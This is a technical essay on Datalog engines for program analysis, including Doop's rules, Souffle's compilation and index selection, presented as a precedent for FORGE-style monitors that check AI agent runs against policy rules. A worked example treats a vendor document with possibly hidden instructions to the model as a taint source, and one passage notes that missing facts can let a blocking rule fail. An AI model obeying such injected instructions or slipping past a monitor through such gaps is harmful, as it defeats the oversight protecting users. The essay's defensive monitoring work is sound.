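# Datalog engines for program analysis as a precedent for checking AI agents against rules

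## Programs and agent runs as facts, and rules that query them

Datalog is a small logic language for querying stored data. A Datalog program consists of facts and rules, and running it derives every further fact that the rules imply. *Datalog for Static Analysis* (Greenman, 2017) traces the language to a 1978 workshop on logic and databases. One of its most successful uses came later, in program analysis, which automatically examines code for bugs and security holes, usually without running it. An analysis tool stores the code's assignments, calls and declarations as rows in a database. Recursive rules can then find, for instance, every path by which untrusted input might reach a sensitive command.

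Datalog rules now also check AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read files, send email or call outside services. A database can store an agent run (one execution of an agent) as a record of messages, tool calls and tool results. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that evaluates Datalog rules over the run so far before each action takes effect. FORGE runs its rules on Soufflé, an engine that grew out of program analysis.

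People who build code analysers have spent about two decades making large sets of recursive rules fast, organising them, and dealing with their false alarms. What someone can learn from this engineering about keeping hundreds of rules correct and fast over agent runs depends on how the rules work and how similar programs and agent runs are as data.

### Facts, rules and the fixpoint

A relation is a named table, and a fact is one row of it. The fact `DependsOn(6, 3)` records that event 6 depends on event 3. A rule gives the conditions under which another fact holds:

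```
Influences(x, y) :- DependsOn(y, x).
Influences(x, z) :- Influences(x, y), Influences(y, z).
```

The letters are variables, `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". So x influences y if y depends on x, and x influences z if x influences some y that influences z. The part before `:-` is the head of the rule, and the part after it is the body. The longer rule is recursive because `Influences` appears in both its head and its body. Without recursion, an author would need a separate rule for each chain length, and no finite list of rules would cover every length.

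The engine applies all the rules to the stored facts, adds the conclusions, and repeats until a round yields nothing new. Logicians call this end state the fixpoint. *Modern Datalog* (Krötzsch, 2025) explains that the engine reaches the same set of facts after finitely many steps, whatever order it applies the rules in. The process is finite because plain rules only recombine values already present, so with *d* distinct values, a two-column relation can hold at most *d* × *d* rows. Loops in the data don't prevent the evaluation from stopping, because deriving a fact twice leaves only one row. *Datalog and Recursive Query Processing* (Green, Huang and colleagues, 2012) runs a reachability program over a graph of four nodes, one of which has a link to itself, and the evaluation stops with seven facts.

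For a fixed set of rules, the work of evaluating them grows polynomially with the amount of data, but if the rule set can grow too, the worst case is exponential. In Krötzsch's proof, the exponent in the bound on the number of facts comes from the number of columns in a table, so a long list of rules over narrow tables is less worrying than a few rules over very wide ones.

Practical Datalog engines add arithmetic and text functions, which can remove the guarantee that a program terminates. For example, the rule `A(x+1) :- A(x)`, given a starting number and no upper limit, generates new numbers forever. Krötzsch lists Soufflé among the many engines that accept such programs and leave termination to the author. This matters for a policy, the rules that decide whether an agent's action may go ahead, because the agent has to wait for the decision. Policy authors can use these functions freely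 to filter values, but they should be wary of recursive rules that use them to create new ones.

### Negation, and why it needs finished tables

Many useful rules concern something absent. Palumbo and colleagues give this one for agents:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so an action without a recorded approval counts as unapproved. This is safe only if the table of approvals is complete before the engine checks for missing ones. Krötzsch shows what can go wrong otherwise with two rules that make a human underage if not an adult, and an adult if not underage. If the only input is that Alice is human, one round derives both that she is underage and that she is an adult, the next derives neither, and the two states alternate forever. An engine that applied the rules one at a time would keep whichever conclusion it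 reached first.

The usual remedy is stratification. It sorts the relations into layers and lets a rule negate only relations in lower layers, which the engine has already finished computing. `HasApproval` is in a lower layer than `Deny`, so the approval rule is allowed. The underage and adult rules cannot be layered this way, because each relation would have to be below the other.

In rules without negation, an extra fact can only add conclusions. With negation, it can also remove one, as when a new `HasApproval` row lifts a denial. An incomplete record of an agent run can make a policy too strict or too lax. If the record lacks an approval that a person gave, the rule above denies an action that the policy should have allowed. If the record lacks the fact that a document came from outside, a rule that blocks actions influenced by outside documents derives nothing, and the action goes through.

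### Points-to and taint analysis

Points-to analysis computes which objects each variable of a program may refer to. Smaragdakis and Balatsouras (2015), in *Pointer Analysis*, use the common simplification of letting one abstract object stand for everything that a given `new` statement creates, since the statement may run millions of times. Stripped of detail, their analysis starts like this:

```
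PointsTo(v, o) :- New(v, o).
PointsTo(v, o) :- Assign(v, w), PointsTo(w, o).
```

A variable points to an object if a statement creates the object and assigns it to that variable, or if the variable receives the value of another variable that points to the object. A program can copy a value through any number of variables, so the analysis needs recursion.

Method calls complicate the recursion. In Java, the method that `obj.fun()` runs depends on the type of the object in `obj`, so the tool needs points-to facts to work out the calls. But a call also passes objects to the method's parameters, so the tool needs the calls to work out points-to facts. Smaragdakis and Balatsouras derive both together, and new facts of either kind can lead to new facts of the other.

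The result is an approximation, because the exact answer is uncomputable in general. In one example, two methods each pass an object to a third, which returns what it receives. Both objects enter the same parameter, so the basic rules derive that either caller may get back the other's object, which never happens when the program runs. Incorrect facts like this are one source of false positives, which are alerts about code that has no real problem in its context.

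Taint analysis tracks a mark that starts on data from an untrusted source, such as a web form, and spreads to whatever that data influences. A sink is a place where tainted data can do harm, such as a database command. A barrier is a check or cleaning step on the way to a sink that makes the data safe. Like points-to analysis, taint analysis needs recursion because any number of assignments and calls may lie between source and sink.

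Taint analysis also relies on points-to facts. If a program stores a tainted value in `x.name` and later reads a value from `y.name`, the taint should pass to the second value only if `x` and `y` may refer to the same object. *P/Taint* (Grech and Smaragdakis, 2017) therefore unifies taint and points-to analysis in a single framework.

### One set of taint rules, two sets of facts

Palumbo and colleagues' policies contain a pair of taint rules. With more general names and a barrier condition added, they become:

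```
Tainted(x) :- Source(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y), not Barrier(x).
Alert(x)   :- Sink(x), Tainted(x).
```

`Barrier` is an input table, complete before the rules start, so the negation is safe. Now take a small program that puts a visitor's text on a web page:

```
1  a = readRequest();
2  b = a;
3  c = wrap(b);        // wrap(s) returns s
4  d = escape(a);
5  writePage(c);
6  writePage(d);
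```

If the visitor sends a script in place of a name, line 5 would deliver it to other people's browsers. Line 6 is harmless, because `escape` neutralises the special characters. As facts, the program becomes:

```
Source(a).
Barrier(d).
Sink(write5).   Sink(write6).
DependsOn(b, a).         // line 2, assignment
DependsOn(s, b).         // line 3, argument passed into wrap
DependsOn(c, s).         // line 3, value returned from wrap
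DependsOn(d, a).         // line 4, result of escape
DependsOn(write5, c).
DependsOn(write6, d).
```

The taint starts at `a` and moves to `b`, the parameter `s`, `c` and the call on line 5, which produces `Alert(write5)`. It stops at `d`. The call on line 6 depends only on `d`, so it produces no alert.

For the agent run, suppose a user asks for a vendor's delivery date to be sent to a customer. Agent A fetches the vendor's document, in which anyone at the vendor could have hidden instructions to the model. It passes the text to a tool that returns one date in a fixed format, then emails the customer. Ordinary code also passes the date directly to agent B, which has seen nothing else from the run and sends its own email.

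```
Source(r3).
Barrier(r5).
Sink(s6).   Sink(s7).
DependsOn(c2, u1).       // A calls read_file after the user's message
DependsOn(r3, c2).       // result: the vendor's document
DependsOn(c4, r3).       // A calls extract_date on the text
DependsOn(r5, c4).       // result: a date
DependsOn(s6, r3).       // A calls send_email, document still in view
DependsOn(s6, r5).
DependsOn(s7, r5).       // B calls send_email, knowing only the date
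```

A full record would also hold edges from the earlier messages and calls to agent A's later steps, but these would not change the outcome. The three rules, unchanged, mark `r3`, `c4` and `s6` and derive `Alert(s6)`. A policy would name that relation `Deny`, and the monitor would block agent A's email and let agent B's pass. Palumbo and colleagues' example is narrower. It denies an external message only if the message is both tainted and dependent on sensitive data, and it uses a second pair of recursive rules to track the sensitive data.

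An event graph is a list of events with edges that show which may have influenced which. It is coarser than the data flow of a program. In the program, the code proves that line 4 is the only way from `a` to `d`. There is no such proof for a language model's output, so FORGE makes each message that a model produces depend on every message in the history it received. The clean date therefore does not help agent A, because its context still contains the document. If agent A itself had written to agent B, that message would be tainted too, whatever it contained. Palumbo and colleagues accept the surplus edges as the cautious choice, because they may cause extra blocking, while a missing edge would prevent the policy from checking part of what happened.

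Another difference is that program analysis starts with a complete set of facts describing all of a program's possible executions, while an agent run is a single execution whose facts arrive event by event. The monitor therefore has to check the rules using only the facts available so far.

### Semi-naive evaluation by hand

Naive evaluation applies every rule to every fact in every round, and most of that work is wasted. Suppose five events form a chain of four dependencies, in which each event after the first depends on the one before it. Event 1 is the source, and there are no barriers. A match is an assignment of values to a rule's variables that makes the rule's body true. Finding a match for the recursive rule requires a join, which pairs a `Tainted` row with a `DependsOn` row that shares an event.

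| Round | New fact | Matches, naive | Matches, semi-naive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Tainted(1) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Tainted(2) | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Tainted(3) | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Tainted(4) | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | Tainted(5) | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | none | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 5 facts | 20 | 5 |

Fifteen of the naive engine's twenty matches are repeats. Five apply the source rule to event 1 again, and ten redo earlier joins. In round 5, for example, the engine derives again that events 2, 3 and 4 are tainted before it gets to event 5. The number of repeats grows with the square of the chain's length. A chain of 1,000 dependencies takes 502,502 matches with the naive method and 1,001 without the repeats.

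Semi-naive evaluation relies on the observation that any fact new in one round must be derived from at least one fact that was new in the previous round, since otherwise the engine would have found it earlier. *Evaluation of Datalog*, a chapter of the 1995 textbook *Foundations of Databases* by Serge Abiteboul, Richard Hull and Victor Vianu, presents this as the method's central idea. The engine therefore keeps the newest facts in a separate table and computes only joins that include at least one of them. In round 5 that table holds only `Tainted(4)`.

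The bookkeeping is more delicate when a recursive relation occurs twice in a rule's body, as in the `Influences` rule. Krötzsch (2025), in *Datalog Evaluation*, works through such a rule on a chain of the same length, computing every pair of connected points:

| Round | New pairs | Matches, naive | Matches, semi-naive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1,2) (2,3) (3,4) (4,5) | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | (1,3) (2,4) (3,5) | 7 | 3 |
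| 3 | (1,4) (2,5) (1,5) | 12 | 5 |
| 4 | none | 14 | 2 |
| Total | 10 pairs | 37 | 14 |

(His slide gives 11 facts, but five points in a row have only ten such pairs.) The engine must join new pairs with older pairs as well as with each other. For example, (1,4) comes from (1,3), which is new in round 2, and (3,4), which dates from round 1. The engine therefore splits the rule in two. One version joins new pairs on the left with all pairs on the right, and the other joins older pairs on the left with new pairs on the right. The second version excludes new pairs from the left so that the engine doesn't combine the same two new pairs twice.

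Four of the fourteen matches are still superfluous, because a chain can be cut in several places: (1,5) turns up three times. An author can avoid this by extending a chain one dependency at a time:

```
Influences(x, z) :- Influences(x, y), DependsOn(z, y).
```

On the same data, this version needs ten matches for the ten pairs but takes one more round. Two rule sets with the same meaning can therefore require different amounts of work, so rule writers have some reason to care how they write a rule. The engine can't always remove the difference, because perfect optimisation is impossible even for plain Datalog. According to Krötzsch's tutorial, this is because no procedure can decide in general whether some of the rules are redundant.

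Both versions also compute unneeded pairs. If the question concerns only what event 2 influences, the pair (1,4) is useless. Engines can instead work backwards from the question, or rewrite the rules so that the constants in the question restrict the forward computation. The textbook calls this rewriting magic sets and reports that forward methods that use it have essentially the same running time as backward ones. The technique suits an agent monitor, which checks one proposed action at a time.

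### Doop, Soufflé and CodeQL

Speed was the early obstacle to analysing programs this way. According to Greenman, Thomas Reps used a Datalog database for an analysis in 1994 and reported that it ran about ten times slower than C, or worse. In 2004 John Whaley and Monica Lam got a demanding form of points-to analysis to finish in minutes on realistic Java programs, but they built a new database engine to do it.

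Doop, which Martin Bravenboer and Yannis Smaragdakis published in 2009, expresses points-to analysis of Java programs in Datalog, including call graph construction. It first ran on LogicBlox's commercial engine. The current version, plast-lab's *Doop*, also covers taint analysis.

Soufflé (2016) is a Datalog engine designed for large-scale program analysis, and it can compile a set of rules into a C++ program.

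CodeQL is GitHub's system for querying code. Its query language, QL, comes from Semmle, a company that built on an academic query engine for Java called CodeQuest. GitHub acquired Semmle in 2019. According to GitHub's *About the QL language*, QL takes its semantics from Datalog and adds classes, which are logical properties that pick out sets of existing values.

Scholz, in *Soufflé*, puts a large Datalog program at about 1,000 relations and gives Doop and a security analysis at Oracle as examples. He calls such a program, in plain Datalog, an "amorphous mass" of rules and declarations, with no way to separate concerns or reuse a fragment, and treats this as a serious engineering problem. Policies for agents have started smaller but are still substantial. For one experiment, Palumbo and colleagues translated the customer service rulebooks of an airline and a retailer, each hundreds of lines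 of English, into Datalog.

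## Doop: a complete Java analysis written as rules

Doop's developers have published an unusually detailed account of how they wrote several hundred rules, how slowly the rules ran at first, and what happened when they switched to another engine. Anyone who maintains a large policy for agents is likely to face the same problems.

### What Doop moved into rules

Earlier tools used rules for only part of the work. Lhoták (2006) wrote Paddle, the most complete framework before Doop, in an extension of Java that adds relations as a data type. Whaley and Lam's 2004 engine, bddbddb, ran the core of a points-to analysis in Datalog. But according to Smaragdakis and Bravenboer, in *Using Datalog for Fast and Easy Program Analysis*, Java code still had to simplify the program beforehand and, for all but the simplest analyses, construct the call graph, the table of which call may run which method. Lhoták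 thought that putting everything into rules "may be difficult or impossible".

The awkward parts of Java are hard to split off because they depend on points-to facts and also produce new ones. A statement `throw e` passes on whatever objects `e` may refer to, and which handler catches them depends on their types and on which methods may have called this one. Reflection, where a program picks a class or method by its name in a string, is worse:

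```
Class c = Class.forName(className);
Object o = c.newInstance();
Method m = c.getMethod(methodName);
m.invoke(o);
```

*More Sound Static Handling of Java Reflection* (2015) notes that these statements may be far apart in the program. The analysis has to follow the class and the method through variables and calls, as it would any other object, to work out what the last line runs. That call may then create further objects. Native methods are written in another language and have no Java code to analyse, so a rule has to state their effect.

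Doop handles all of this in Datalog. Some of the rules closely follow the official Java specification, whose text the developers keep beside them as comments. The rule for casting one array type to another looks roughly like this:

```
// A program may cast array type s to array type t
// if it may cast the element type of s to that of t.
MayCast(s, t) :- Element(s, x), Element(t, y), MayCast(x, y),
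                 IsObjectType(x), IsObjectType(y).
```

Palumbo and colleagues had a similar task when they translated customer service rulebooks into Datalog. Keeping each original sentence next to its rule lets a reader compare the two.

By 2014 the common core of Doop had over 600 rules. *Introspective Analysis* (Smaragdakis, Kastrinis and Balatsouras, 2014) models the essential logic in ten, and the rest cover reflection, native methods, threads, string constants and other details of Java. A large policy for agents may well be similar, with a few rules that spread taint and hundreds that describe particular tools and exceptions.

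### One rule set, many analyses

The basic points-to rules mix up the objects that different callers pass to a shared method. Context-sensitive analysis removes this error by keeping separate facts for each calling context (unrelated to a language model's context). The method's parameter then refers to one object for the first caller and another for the second, and each caller gets back only its own.

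Analysis designers can choose what counts as a context. Smaragdakis, Bravenboer and Lhoták compare the two main kinds in *Pick Your Contexts Well*. In a call-site-sensitive analysis, the context is the instruction that makes the call. In an object-sensitive analysis, it is the `new` statement that created the object on which the method is called. If a program calls `a1.foo(x)` on one line and `a2.foo(y)` on another, a call-site-sensitive analysis always analyzes the two calls separately. An object-sensitive analysis may produce one case, two or many, depending on how many `new` statements could have created `a1` and `a2`.

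In Doop, most rules just pass contexts along. With contexts added, the assignment rule becomes:

```
PointsTo(v, c, o, h) :- Assign(v, w), PointsTo(w, c, o, h).
```

Here `c` is the context of the variables and `h` is a context stored with the object, which distinguishes objects that the same `new` statement creates in different circumstances. Only the rules for method calls and object creation build new contexts. Simplified, the rule for a method call is:

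```
Calls(i, c, m, d) :- VirtualCall(i, base, sig, caller),
                     Reachable(caller, c), PointsTo(base, c, o, h),
                     LookUp(o, sig, m), d = Merge(o, h, i, c).
```

If the program can reach call `i` in context `c`, and the call is on an object `o` whose version of the method is `m`, the analysis examines `m` in a context `d` that `Merge` computes. A similar function, `Record`, computes the context stored with a new object. Smaragdakis's *Declarative Static Program Analysis* gives nine core rules that can express almost every analysis of this type once someone defines `Merge`, `Record` and a variant of `Merge` for static calls, which have no object. In the table, "object" means the `new` statement that created the object, and "+heap" means that objects carry contexts too.

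| Analysis | Context of a called method (`Merge`) | Context stored with a new object (`Record`) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context-insensitive | one constant | one constant |
| 1-call-site+heap | the call instruction | the current context |
| 1-object+heap | the object the method runs on | the current context |
| 2-object+heap, as in Paddle | that object and the caller's object | first item of the current context |
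| 2-object+heap, original definition | that object and the object whose method created it | first item of the current context |

Researchers had used the same name for the analyses in the last two rows, and writing both as settings of one rule set exposed the difference. Smaragdakis and colleagues found that Paddle's choice loses a lot of precision and is often slower than the original definition. They also tried using classes instead of `new` statements in the context. Using the object's own class worked very badly, but using a class that bounds the type of the object's creator was at least twice as fast as the object-sensitive analysis, with almost the same precision.

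More context can make an analysis faster or much slower. Suppose a method's parameter may refer to 100 objects, and the analysis distinguishes ten contexts. At best, each context gets ten of the objects, so the table still has 100 rows and later rules have less to combine. At worst, every context gets all 100, and the analysis stores 1,000 rows without any gain in precision. *Introspective Analysis* explains running times on DaCapo, a standard suite of Java programs, this way. A 2-object+heap analysis handled most of the ten programs in under 200 seconds, but two took more than 1,000 seconds, and two others, the database hsqldb and the Python interpreter jython, had not finished after 90 minutes. Size doesn't explain the difference, since some of the fast programs were at least as large as the slow ones.

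The remedy in that paper is to run a context-insensitive analysis first and use its results to find the calls and objects for which extra context would take too much computation. A second run gives those a context that takes less computation and everything else a precise one. This needs only a small change to the rules: a second copy of the call rule and of the object-creation rule, with an input table that sets which copy applies to each call or object. With one setting, every program finished in under 12 minutes, still with much better precision than without contexts. Another setting kept about two thirds of the precision gained from full context and finished in under 20 minutes on all programs but one. Later work on Soufflé, *An efficient tunable selective points-to analysis for large codebases*, extends Doop to choose the depth of context for each `new` statement, and lets users who know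 the code adjust the choice.

### Fifteen times faster than Paddle

In 2009 Doop's developers compared it with Paddle on the DaCapo programs. They gave both tools the same logical definitions, so the results were identical and only the running times differed. They also timed more precise versions of some of the analyses. Smaragdakis's talk lists the speedups over Paddle:

| Analysis | Same results as Paddle | More precise results |
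| --- | --- | --- |
| 1-call-site | 16.3× | 9.7× |
| 1-object | 15.2× | not listed |
| 1-call-site+heap | 7.3× | 12.3× |
| 1-object+heap | 6.6× | 3× |

In the 1-call-site+heap analysis, the more precise version of Doop beat Paddle by the larger margin, probably because it derived fewer useless facts. Doop also completed several deeper analyses that Paddle could not.

These are the developers' own measurements, and they compare whole systems that differ in engine, data structure and amount of tuning. To explain the results, the developers first point to the data structure. Paddle and bddbddb store relations as binary decision diagrams, which represent a table as a graph of yes/no tests on the bits of each row and store shared parts only once. This saves a lot of memory when rows are similar, but reading a 48-bit row means following 48 links, and the compression depends on the order of the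 tests. Smaragdakis reports that no single order suits all the large relations, and that the number of facts stored per graph node commonly differs thirtyfold between them. Doop stores every row explicitly, as an ordinary database does.

Doop's developers found that it did not scale at all without both explicit tables and two changes to its rules. According to Smaragdakis and Bravenboer, even a 1-object+heap analysis was at first infeasible on realistic programs, because some tables filled up with rows that added no precision. The first change was to stop distinguishing contexts for static initialisers, the code that sets up a class, since the results are the same in every context. The second was to work out exceptions during the points-to analysis, which made the core rules more recursive but improved precision and speed. The developers also think they would have struggled to try such changes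 in a tool written in ordinary code, whereas in Doop each one took a few edited or added rules.

The rules also needed tuning by hand. Smaragdakis and Bravenboer write that unoptimised analyses typically ran over 1,000 times more slowly, and Smaragdakis said in a talk that tuning made them four orders of magnitude faster. Both figures far exceed Doop's speed advantage over Paddle, so without tuning Doop would have been much slower than Paddle.

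### Tuning a recursive rule by hand

Semi-naive evaluation, which joins only with facts new in the last round, saves little if the engine has to search a whole table for the facts that match each new one. An index avoids this search by keeping the table sorted by one or more columns, but it only helps with lookups by those columns. A phone book sorted by surname, for example, doesn't help you find everyone called Maria.

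Take the assignment rule without contexts:

```
PointsTo(v, o) :- Assign(v, w), PointsTo(w, o).
```

In each round, the new facts have the form `PointsTo(w, o)`, and the engine must find every `v` that receives the value of `w`. If `Assign` is sorted by `v`, the engine has to read the whole table in every round, even if the last round produced only one fact. In a program with 100,000 assignments, 200 rounds would mean reading 20 million rows, most of them unnecessarily. If the programmer swaps the columns so that the engine sorts by `w`, it finds the matching rows directly, and the meaning of the rule stays the same.

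This fix is harder when a rule contains two recursive relations. The rule for a statement `v = base.f`, which reads a field of an object, is one example:

```
PointsTo(v, o) :- Load(v, base, f), PointsTo(base, b),
                  FieldPointsTo(b, f, o).
```

If the new fact is that `base` may refer to `b`, the engine looks up the statements that read from `base`, then the contents of those fields of `b`, which is quick with the right indexes. If the new fact is instead that field `f` of object `b` can contain `o`, the engine could go through every statement that reads a field `f` and check whether the variable it reads from may refer to `b`. Or it could go through every variable that may refer to `b` and check whether the program reads `f` from it. Both ways produce many candidates that fail. The second also needs `PointsTo` indexed by object, but the engine allowed only one index per relation,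 as Shiri and Evan (2010) explain in *Strictly Declarative Specification of Sophisticated Points-to Analysis*.

Doop's developers got around the limit by adding relations, a technique that Shiri and Evan call join folding. For the field rule, it gives:

```
LoadFrom(v, b, f) :- Load(v, base, f), PointsTo(base, b).
PointsTo(v, o)    :- LoadFrom(v, b, f), FieldPointsTo(b, f, o).
```

The new table `LoadFrom` records that `v` may receive whatever field `f` of object `b` contains. If the engine sorts both `LoadFrom` and `FieldPointsTo` by `b` and `f`, it can use a new row in either table to look up the matching rows in the other directly. However, the engine must store and update an extra table.

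Shrinking the input also saves work. If a program contains `p = q`, `r = p` and `r = q`, the last assignment is redundant for a points-to analysis, so a preliminary step can delete it. Smaragdakis reports that this step removed 97% of assignments between variables and more than 30% of the context-sensitive points-to facts. It sped up the analysis by only 20% on average and 110% at best. The simplified program would no longer run correctly, but the analysis gives equivalent results on it.

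### Moving the rules to Soufflé

Doop originally ran on version 3 of LogicBlox's engine, which could not use several processor cores for one analysis. *Porting Doop to Soufflé* (Antoniadis, Triantafyllou and Smaragdakis, 2017) describes moving it to Soufflé, which can. Doop had several thousand rules by then, and the move took about ten person-months.

The logic carried over, but the code around it needed many changes. LogicBlox tracks each value's type while the rules run and can infer the types of most relations. Soufflé did neither, so the team added relations that record types, along with several dozen declarations. They also rewrote the code that constructs contexts. LogicBlox creates a new value through a special constructor relation, while Soufflé can more simply build a record such as `[invocation]` directly in a rule. LogicBlox could stop with an error if a relation meant to hold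 one value per key received two, but Soufflé had no such check. Soufflé also couldn't delete facts during a run, so the step that removes redundant assignments had to export its results and read them back in. The two versions ended up about the same size, and the team found LogicBlox easier to develop with.

The division of tuning work between programmer and engine was almost reversed:

| Decision | LogicBlox, version 3 | Soufflé, 2017 |
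| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of joins in a rule | engine, from current table sizes | programmer, fixed in advance |
| Indexes | programmer | engine |

Soufflé turns a rule into nested loops, with the relation written first as the outermost loop. In the folded field rule, the default order goes through `LoadFrom` and looks up matches in `FieldPointsTo`. That works well when the new rows are in `LoadFrom`, because there are few of them. When the new rows are in `FieldPointsTo`, the engine would go through the entire `LoadFrom` table to find partners for a handful of facts. The programmer therefore adds a line to reverse the order in that case:

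```
PointsTo(v, o) :- LoadFrom(v, b, f), FieldPointsTo(b, f, o).
.plan 1:(2,1)
```

Some rules have no order that suits every analysis. One Doop rule joins `Reachable`, which lists the methods that the program can reach and their contexts, with a table of objects that those methods create. Without contexts, `Reachable` is small and should come first. With deep contexts, a single round can add a huge number of rows to it, and it should come later. The team's solution was to create a table of reachable methods without their contexts and put that first in the rule:

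```
PointsTo(v, c, o, h) :- OptReachable(m), Alloc(o, v, m),
                        Reachable(c, m), HeapContext(c, h).
```

`OptReachable` is logically redundant because it contains every method in `Reachable`. It exists only to give the engine a short list to start from.

Antoniadis and colleagues timed three analyses of the DaCapo programs on a 24-core machine. On a single thread, Soufflé was faster than LogicBlox excluding the time to compile the rules, and up to about 1.7 times slower including it. An analyst can reuse the compiled rules on other programs, so compilation time matters less the more often the analysis runs. Using more threads often more than doubled the speed. The largest gain was 3.9 times, for a 2-object+heap analysis of the program bloat, and there was no further benefit beyond eight threads. The figures come from single runs, and the team had not finished porting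 the reflection rules.

They also note that someone with many programs to analyse should run one single-threaded analysis per core. The same probably applies to a monitor that serves many agents at once.

Zisis (2019), in *Performance optimization on Declarative Points-to Analysis using the Souffle Datalog Engine*, made the same move with cclyzer, a points-to analysis for C and C++ programs. The LogicBlox version had separate code for each of three context settings. Zisis combined them into one core by having the rules request contexts through a table:

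```
context_request(c, i), Pending(c, i, m) :- Call(i, m), InContext(i, c).
Target(d, m) :- Pending(c, i, m), context_response(c, i, d).
```

A small, separate set of rules reads each request, builds the context `d` and writes it to `context_response`. Only those rules and their types change between settings, so the design does the same job as `Merge` in Doop. Zisis also replaced LogicBlox's built-in consistency checks with ordinary rules that list violations, such as every value missing from a table where it should appear. The developer switches these rules on for testing. The same approach would work for a policy, where a rule could list every tool whose output has not been labeled as trusted or untrusted.

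On 100 small Unix utilities, the compiled Soufflé version took 95% less time than LogicBlox on average. Doop gained far less on one thread. The utilities may have gained more partly because LogicBlox sets up a full database for each program, however small. Compiling the rules adds three to five minutes whenever the context setting changes. Zisis also ran a larger test on part of the Chromium browser. With one call site of context, four threads reduced the time from 77 minutes to 54, and more threads didn't help. All three context settings took 76 or 77 minutes on one thread, which suggests that most of the time went on work they share, such as reading and writing tables.

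In both ports, the developers could preserve the meaning of the rules and check it by comparing the two engines' output. They had no such guarantee for speed, because it depended on decisions that each engine leaves to different people. Tuning can also break without a change of engine. Antoniadis and colleagues warn that `.plan` lines are brittle, because removing one rule can change which relations depend on each other recursively and so invalidate the plans for other rules. Deleting one rule from a policy could therefore slow down other rules, and tests that check only which actions the policy allows would not catch the slowdown.

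## Soufflé: turning rules into a compiled program

Soufflé translates Datalog rules into a C++ program that can compute only those rules, and it does this before the program reads any facts. The translator can plan the indexes because the rules determine which columns each join will search. A good join order depends on how large the tables will become, which can't be worked out from the rules alone. When Doop's developers moved their rules to Soufflé, they therefore no longer had to choose indexes, but they did have to fix the join orders themselves.

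### From a rule to a loop

Take the recursive taint rule. In Soufflé's notation, `!` means "not":

```
Tainted(x) :- Tainted(y), DependsOn(x, y), !Barrier(x).
```

Soufflé first checks the rules for errors and simplifies them where it can, for instance by dropping redundant conditions. It then writes a short program for a relational algebra machine, an abstract machine whose instructions search, filter and fill tables. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Interpreter for Datalog by De-specializing Relations*, give the instructions for a rule of the same shape, which finds parts of a program that no security check protects. With different names and slightly simplified, they are:

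```
COPY Source INTO Tainted AND delta
LOOP
  FOR t IN delta
    FOR d IN DependsOn WHERE d.y = t.x
      IF d.x NOT IN Barrier AND d.x NOT IN Tainted
        INSERT d.x INTO new
  BREAK IF new IS EMPTY
  MERGE new INTO Tainted
  SWAP delta AND new
  CLEAR new
END LOOP
```

This is semi-naive evaluation written out for one rule. The table `delta` holds the facts from the last round, and `new` collects those from the current round. In the agent run with the vendor's document, `delta` starts with `r3`. The inner loop finds two events that depend on it, `c4` and `s6`, and puts both into `new`. In the next round it finds only `r5`, which depends on `c4`, and rejects it because it is a barrier. `new` is then empty, so the outer loop ends.

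The program has searched `DependsOn` three times. Without an index, each search reads all seven rows, 21 in total. An index sorted by the second column reduces that to the three rows that match.

In the last stage, Soufflé turns each of these loops into a C++ loop over a data structure built for that table, and an ordinary C++ compiler produces the executable.

### Specialising an interpreter

Soufflé's developers describe these translations as Futamura projections, after Yoshihiko Futamura, who published the idea in 1971. *Flan*, by Abeysinghe, Xhebraj and Rompf, illustrates the idea with a simple function that raises a number `b` to the power `n`. The general version checks `n` and calls itself again at every step. If `n` is always 5, a tool can work through those steps in advance and leave only `b * b * b * b * b`. The new function computes only fifth powers, but it avoids those checks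 and calls.

An interpreter is also a function of two inputs, a program and the program's data. If the program is fixed, a tool can specialise the interpreter to it in the same way:

```
Interpreter(rules, facts) = P(facts)     where P = Mix(Interpreter, rules)
```

`Mix` is the specialising tool, and `P` is a program that needs only the facts. In Soufflé's documentation, the interpreter is the general procedure for semi-naive evaluation, the fixed program is the set of rules, and the result is the loop above. Soufflé then specialises again, with the loop as the fixed program, to produce C++ code full of templates. The C++ compiler specialises a third time when it fills in the templates.

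The third step speeds up the comparison of two rows. An index on a three-column table might sort by the third column and then by the first. A general comparison function has to read that order from memory every time. Soufflé passes the order to the C++ compiler as a template parameter, and the compiler produces code that compares the third values and, if they are equal, the first. An analysis may compare rows billions of times, so saving a few instructions on each comparison has a large effect.

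Soufflé can also generate C++ header files, which a developer can build into another application. A monitor written in C++ could therefore contain its policy as ordinary code and would not have to start a separate program.

### Finding the fewest indexes

A rule library searches the same table in many different ways. Suppose a table `Read(x, y)` records that agent x has read file y, and the rules search it in three ways: for all the files that a given agent has read, for all the agents that have read a given file, and for one particular pair. The sets of columns with known values are {x}, {y} and {x, y}. One index per search would make three, but two are enough:

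| Index sorted by x, then y | Index sorted by y, then x |
| --- | --- |
| (A, f1) | (A, f1) |
| (A, f3) | (B, f1) |
| (B, f1) | (C, f1) |
| (B, f2) | (B, f2) |
| (C, f1) | (A, f3) |

In the first index, the rows for agent B are next to each other, so the engine can jump to the first and stop after the last. The same index works for the search for (B, f2), because the files are in order within each agent's rows. The search for file f1 needs the second index, because f1's rows are first, third and fifth in the first one. No single index can serve both {x} and {y}, because one needs x as the first column and the other needs y.

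More generally, an index serves every search whose columns come first in its sort order. Two searches can therefore share an index only if the columns of one are a subset of the columns of the other. A chain is a list of searches in which each contains the one before, such as {x}, {x, y}, {x, y, z}. One index can serve a chain if it sorts first by the columns of the smallest search, then by those that the next one adds, and so on. The smallest number of indexes is therefore the smallest number of chains that covers all the searches. This equals the size of the largest group of searches in which none contains another, by Dilworth's theorem. In the earlier example that group is {x} and {y}, so two indexes are needed.

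*Automatic Index Selection for Large-Scale Datalog Computation* (2019) finds the chains by solving a matching problem. An arrow runs from each search to every larger search that contains it. The method picks as many arrows as possible, with at most one picked arrow leaving each search and at most one arriving. Each picked arrow joins two pieces of a chain, so the number of indexes is the number of searches minus the number of picked arrows. In the example, both arrows lead to {x, y}, so only one can be picked, and the three searches need two indexes.

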